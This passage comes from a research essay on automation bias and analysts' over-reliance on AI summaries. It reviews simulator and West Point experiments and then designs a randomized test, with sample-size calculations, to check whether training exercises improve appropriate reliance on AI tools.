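| One wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | Fewer people followed the next wrong diagnosis | A few people still followed it |

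An analyst who practises only on invented citations may learn to look up sources but still trust an incomplete search. A class on software that recognises vehicles should include both a lorry that the software labels as a launcher and a launcher that it fails to label. The proposed mobilisation exercise includes a distorted source and an omission, but it covers both kinds of error only if the instructor discusses each separately in the debrief.

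Checking also fails to catch some errors. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had looked at every reading that would have exposed it. In Bahner's experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had likewise looked at all the relevant data. Four of the five in Reichenbach's experiment seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they saw, so an instructor who teaches analysts to open the cited document should also make them state what it contains.

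*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is much more pessimistic. It concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The experiments are compatible with that if "prevent" means eliminate, because exposure reduced particular errors in small groups but no experiment eliminated them in all its participants. The finding about teams suggests that seven people around a table may not catch what one person misses.

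Several features of the simulator favour training. The students had practised diagnosing faults by hand, faced the same kind of failure again within hours, and could get conclusive evidence with a few clicks. Analysts often have incomplete evidence and wait months to learn the truth, if they learn it at all. The experiments also ended on the day of the failure, so they did not test whether the effect would last until the following week.

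### The same idea with language models

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a language model. Such a study would expose one group to planted errors in training, give another group only a warning, and then compare their later work. Recent research covers parts of the problem.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which people completed three tasks with a model whose answers contained plausible misinformation. The errors imitated invented facts, outdated knowledge and the effects of malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Participants could also use a search engine on the same screen. The researchers logged what participants did and measured how much of the misinformation ended up in their finished work. This method is close to the log and answer key proposed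 for analysts, but the study observed people's behavior and did not try to train them.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why teaching users about a model's failure patterns has had limited success. Earlier researchers had used software to find the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail, and had then described these patterns to users. Stringham and colleagues show that such patterns exist, so a lack of patterns does not explain the limited success. They conclude that the method needs better ways of finding the patterns automatically and a better measure of success. In their user study, teaching helped on the measure they propose but did not improve the accuracy of person and model working together.

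That second measure is the one an intelligence agency would care about, so the result is only a modest success. The result also concerns descriptions of failures, which resemble Bahner's warning more than her missed alarms. An exercise requires only two or three well-documented failure patterns, so a designer does not need to wait for better software to find them. It is unknown whether analysts would then apply those patterns to questions that look different.

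Another approach is to change the tool's answers instead of training its users. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tests how explanations, sources and inconsistencies in an answer affect people's reliance on it. Reviewing earlier work, it notes that only some ways of expressing a model's uncertainty have helped, and that appropriate reliance remains hard to achieve. If displaying the cited passage beside each claim helped analysts as much as a course does, it would probably be cheaper than sending them all on one, and the benefit wouldn't depend on their remembering what they were taught.

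### Memorable failures, enjoyment and distrust

Supporters of exercises say that people remember failures they have lived through. The spacecraft experiments support this claim, because students who had experienced a missed alarm did far better than students who had only been told that one could happen. In the Sirius research, games that showed players their own mistakes mostly worked better than videos that described other people's. Students at the Naval War College tended to agree (3.9 out of 5) that their team's mistakes had taught them more than its successes.

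None of these studies isolates the effect of memorability. The Sirius games lasted about twice as long as the videos and added practice and feedback, and any of these differences could explain their advantage. Morewedge and colleagues say they do not know precisely why the games worked better. The students in the spacecraft experiments may have remembered their failure vividly, or they may just have revised their estimate of how often the aid would miss something.

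Most published exercises on AI failures do not have participants make the mistake themselves. In Deepfake Incident Response, players hear that FakeFinder may be faulty before they can rely on it. In the face-matching incident, a fictional colleague makes the mistake. Participants in such sessions are more like the students who received the warning than those who experienced the missed alarms. Arguing about a fictional failure for ninety minutes may well leave more of an impression than a one-sentence warning, but this has not been tested. There is much better evidence for exercises in which analysts use a working tool, write down a false claim, and later see the passage that contradicts it.

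Enjoyment does no harm and makes students more willing to take the next course, but it is a problem when organisers offer enjoyment or confidence as evidence of learning. War at Sea players agreed, at 4.2 out of 5, that the game had improved their problem-solving and decision-making, but the survey did not test those skills. The trained students in Paris made better decisions but were less sure of them. Evaluators who asked only whether the students felt more confident could have judged that training a failure.

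The worry about general distrust is harder to settle. In the 2010 experiment, students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the first wrong diagnosis and stayed below the other group's, even though the aid was then right 20 times in a row. Yet they did not start ignoring it. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92% in the other group, and took no longer to decide. The disappointing result of the 2008 experiment is also encouraging in this respect. Missed alarms did not lead the students to check the diagnoses more, as they would have if they had become suspicious of everything.

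Neither experiment reports how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, though, and checking was quick in both. An analyst who needs half an hour to verify each answer may abandon the tool after a bad experience. The published exercises cannot rule this out either, because they have no record of what participants later did with tools that worked.

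## Testing whether an exercise works

To tell whether an exercise made analysts more careful or merely more suspicious, an evaluator has to see how they treat both good and bad advice from the same tool. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe a short test that does this. They used it to study how cadets at the US Military Academy respond to AI, but an instructor could adapt it to evaluate an exercise.

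### The aircraft test

Participants look at a picture of an aircraft and decide whether it is friendly or hostile, using a guide to the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They begin with five practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they have seven or ten seconds to answer, and part of the aircraft is hidden. The last five rounds are harder.

After giving a first answer, the participant sees a recommendation of "friendly" or "enemy". It comes from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The participant then keeps or changes the answer. In some rounds the participant gets no advice, and the first answer stands. The survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes.

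The researchers decide at random whether the advice is correct, so they can sort responses into four outcomes: following correct advice, rejecting wrong advice, following wrong advice (automation bias) and rejecting correct advice (algorithm aversion).

In May 2025, 236 cadets (45% of those invited) completed the survey for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. This comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

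Cadets changed their answers at a rate of 0.065, compared with 0.116 for the public. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (0.085) than when it was described as still in testing (0.046), while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description didn't indicate whether the advice was correct. The cadets responded sensibly to the description they were given, but descriptions of real tools could be just as uninformative.

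The paper's descriptive tables, which cover every round with advice, give much higher switching rates of 0.14 for cadets (2,072 rounds) and 0.23 for the public (6,254 rounds). Horowitz and Kahn, counting the same way, also found a rate of 0.23 in the full public survey. Kahn and colleagues do not explain what the lower rates count. Including the rounds without advice would reduce the public's rate only to about 0.20, so the lower rates must leave out some switches or use a different denominator. The table rates are safer to quote for how often people changed their minds after advice. On either count, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public.

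### Counting only real opportunities

A switching rate does not show whether people were right to switch, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. Kahn and colleagues therefore also examined accuracy in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups appeared to reject good advice in about 45% of trials.

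The 45% is probably misleading. The paper describes the cadets' 516 trials as ones in which the AI contradicted their first answer, but 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The advice would have been right in about 258 of those trials, and the paper counts 229 rejections of good advice. Cadets answered 77% of practice rounds correctly. If their first answers were equally accurate here, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times. Most of the 229 "rejections" must then be cases in which cadets had the right answer, learned that the AI agreed and kept it.

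*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version of the four outcomes. It leaves out trials in which the advice agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

| First answer | AI's advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong advice rejected | Wrong advice followed: overreliance |
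| Wrong | Right | Good advice rejected: aversion | Good advice followed |
| Same as the advice | Right or wrong | Not scored | Not scored |

The rate at which AI misleads people and the rate at which they miss its help are measured over different sets of cases. For example, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions with AI help, reports that AI misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and that they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help.

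The West Point figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are unsuitable for this purpose because they count all trials, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI's advice is wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that 18.2% of the public and 8.3% of cadets would follow it. Even these rates include people whose first answer was already wrong.

### Why the cadets' results cannot be credited to training

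Defense One reported the study under the headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The study did not compare trained with untrained cadets, or test the same cadets before and after a course. In the same article, Horowitz said more cautiously that the results suggest such training "could be effective".

One problem is that chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair. They say the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, doubt that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed much, and consider the cadets' training the most important difference between the groups. The last point assumes what the comparison would need to show. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from wider exposure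 since 2022, and that they cannot prove training made the difference.

The groups would have differed even if they had been surveyed on the same day. West Point selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The cadets were also far better at the task. The public got 52% of practice rounds right, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from a tool described as well tested, so the public's errors may come more from weak skill at recognising aircraft than from too much faith in AI.

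The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and AI background (a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience). But scores from five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. In the same model, AI background had no significant link with following wrong advice, which fits poorly with the idea that cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

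A little AI education could do harm. In the full public survey, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background switched to match AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the range and 16% for those at the top. These differences between groups do not show that learning changes behaviour, and some of the switches were improvements. Still, a short course might move beginners only as far as the middle, so an evaluation must be able to detect whether a course makes people perform worse.

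Random assignment removes most of these problems. If West Point had randomly assigned cadets to take an AI class in either the autumn or the spring, then tested everyone at Christmas, selection and the passage of time would have affected both groups alike.

### A version for analysts

In a version for analysts, each item could be a few short reports about an invented country and a question with one defensible answer, such as "Had the brigade left its barracks by 6 May?" The analyst reads the reports, answers the question and states how confident she is. She then sees an AI summary that answers the same question, and may revise her answer. Every analyst sees the same saved summaries.

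A 20-item test could have 15 correct summaries and five with seeded errors. The tool would then be only 75% accurate, which may put some analysts on guard. But at 90% accuracy, the test would need 50 items to include five errors.

Two experts should answer every test item independently, and the designer should drop any they disagree on. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), measured overreliance fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the researchers excluded 23 ambiguous images out of 50. The AI raised no false alarms on the remaining 27, so the experiment could not show whether people would accept one. A test for analysts therefore needs some summaries that report a movement that never happened and some that miss a real one.

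Asking for a first answer makes the four outcomes measurable, but it also forces analysts to read reports they might skip at work. A few extra items should therefore show the summary first and log which reports the analyst opens. A few more should have no summary, because people also make mistakes without AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) used a control group without AI suggestions for this reason, while *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) first gave clinicians three cases to handle alone.

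The evaluator randomly assigns people to the exercise, a lecture or an unrelated class, all of the same length. The lecture should cover the same facts about AI failures as the exercise, so that any difference in scores between the two groups reflects the teaching method. Everyone takes the test before the session, within two weeks after it and again about four months later.

This schedule needs three sets of items of similar difficulty. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) recommends rotating such sets, so that a third of each group starts with set A, a third with B and a third with C. Without rotation, high scores on an easy final set could look like lasting improvement. Trattner's protocol removes the AI for the delayed test to measure what people can do without it, but a test of reliance has to keep the AI available.

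Participants should not learn the answers until after the last test, which is acceptable when the exercise is set in an invented country. They should also receive the last test as ordinary work in another course, as they did with the racing case in the Paris study of *Missing*.

Evaluators have to read the two error rates together. Suppose an analyst's first answers are right on 16 of the 20 items, 12 with correct summaries and four with wrong ones. The summaries could mislead her on those four items, and could help her on three of the items she got wrong. After the lecture, she is misled once and accepts help twice, so she finishes with 17 right. After an exercise that taught her to distrust everything, she is never misled and never helped, so she finishes with 16. An evaluator who scored only overreliance would consider the exercise a complete success, even though she got fewer items right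 than after the lecture.

A questionnaire about trust cannot replace this scoring. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

The evaluator should specify one main comparison before the test begins. Comparing the exercise with both the lecture and the unrelated class, on two error rates and at two later dates, gives eight comparisons. If the exercise had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level would still be about one in three. A sensible main comparison is how often the exercise group and the lecture group follow wrong summaries after four months.

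### How many people the test needs

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose 9% of people follow a wrong summary after the lecture and the exercise cuts this to 4.5%. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If every trial were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

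*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.09 and *p*₂ = 0.045, *n* is about 484 trials. Each person completes five, but a person who follows one wrong summary is more likely to follow another, so five trials from one person provide less information than single trials from five people. If the correlation between a person's trials is 0.1, the total must rise by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 678 trials, or 136 people in each group.

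The answer depends heavily on the starting rate and the size of the improvement.

| Rate of following wrong summaries | Independent trials per group | People per group, five trials each |
|---|---|---|
| From 9% to 4.5% | 484 | 136 |
| From 18% to 9% | 223 | 63 |
| From 40% to 20% | 79 | 22 |
| From 18% to 14% | 1,315 | 369 |

The 9% in the first row matches the public's rate in the aircraft test, but that rate included trials with correct advice. The second row is closer to what happened when the advice was wrong. The last row shows an improvement of about a fifth, similar to the effect of *Missing* on the Paris students.

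Error rates from other tasks are a poor guide to analysts' error rates. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong on 66% of the items where the AI was wrong, and people recruited online were wrong on 76%, although some would have made those mistakes without the label. A pilot with about 20 analysts would give a better but still rough starting estimate.

Giving each analyst more wrong summaries helps less than one might expect. With ten each instead of five, the scenario in the first row still requires 92 people per group. With five each, it requires 213 if the correlation between a person's trials is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Trattner recommends simulating the planned study instead of relying on a simple formula, partly because the items vary as well as the people. One unusually obvious error among five could distort the result no matter how many analysts took the test.

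People also drop out. If 80% return after four months, each group must start with 170 people to end with 136 completed tests, for a total of 510 across the three groups. The groups that used a language model at the Command and General Staff College had 16 officers each, so the test would require 32 groups of that size. Even the sample size in the second row of the table would require 15.

Teaching people in groups further increases the number of participants needed, because everyone in a seminar hears the same debrief from the same moderator. If scores within a seminar of 16 have a correlation of only 0.05, the number needed rises from 136 to 238.

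A small study can miss a real increase in aversion, so showing that the exercise did not cause one requires a separate sample size calculation. Suppose analysts reject good advice in 40% of the cases where they need it, and the school wants to rule out a rise of more than ten percentage points. With three such cases per person and the same correlation between a person's trials, the study needs about 119 people per group.

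### What a small course can do

A single seminar of 16 could provide two groups of eight. If each person gets five wrong summaries, each group has 40 trials. A 9% rate would then mean about four mistakes and a 4.5% rate about two, a difference that one careless student could account for.

The best remedy is to pool cohorts. Suppose four schools each contribute two seminars of 16 people every term, for a total of 128. If they drop the unrelated class and compare only the exercise with the lecture, they could collect the 340 people needed for the first row of the table in three terms. That estimate allows for dropout but not for the effect of shared teaching. Each school should randomly assign people within each cohort. If one year's class got the lecture and the next year's got the exercise, the comparison would have the same weakness as the West Point study, because students' experience of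 AI would have changed in between.

Pooling works only if the schools use the same reports, saved summaries, answer key, lecture and instructions for moderators. They can divide the work by each writing a few items and checking another school's. They should keep the items out of general circulation and replace any that students start to recognise.

A school that does not want to withhold the exercise from anyone can stagger it. Half the seminars, chosen at random, play in the second week, and the rest play near the end of the course. The school can test everyone in between to compare people who have played with people who have not. This comparison is possible only until the second group plays, so a school that wants to measure effects after four months has to make that group wait that long.

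A course that can't do any of this should still give the test before and after the exercise and publish the counts, including how many people dropped out. With 16 people, the result will be too uncertain to show whether the exercise works, but the counts will help the next school choose a realistic starting rate and find the items that were too easy.
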